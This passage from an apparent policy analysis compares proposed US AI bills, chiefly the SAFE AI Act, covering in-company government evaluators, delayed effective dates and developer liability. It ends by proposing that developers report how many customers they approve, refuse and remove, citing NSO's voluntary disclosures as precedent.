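The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the bills and the only one with a Republican sponsor. Its government evaluators would work inside the companies, so they wouldn't have to rely on a seller's description of its own product, as outsiders had to with Pegasus. But most of the measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models stay about six months behind restricted models at hacking, they could match the restricted models of December 2026 a year before the rules apply.

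All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive. Hashim and colleagues describe the bills as focusing much more on whether a model is safe to release than on who may use a restricted one. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, but when the fourteen-person testing firm uses a model to break into a rival bidder's email, the model is doing what its user intended.

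Congress could address some of this with a short amendment requiring developers to report how many customers they approve, refuse and remove, and to tell refused applicants why. NSO published some of those numbers voluntarily, so reporting them can't be very difficult.
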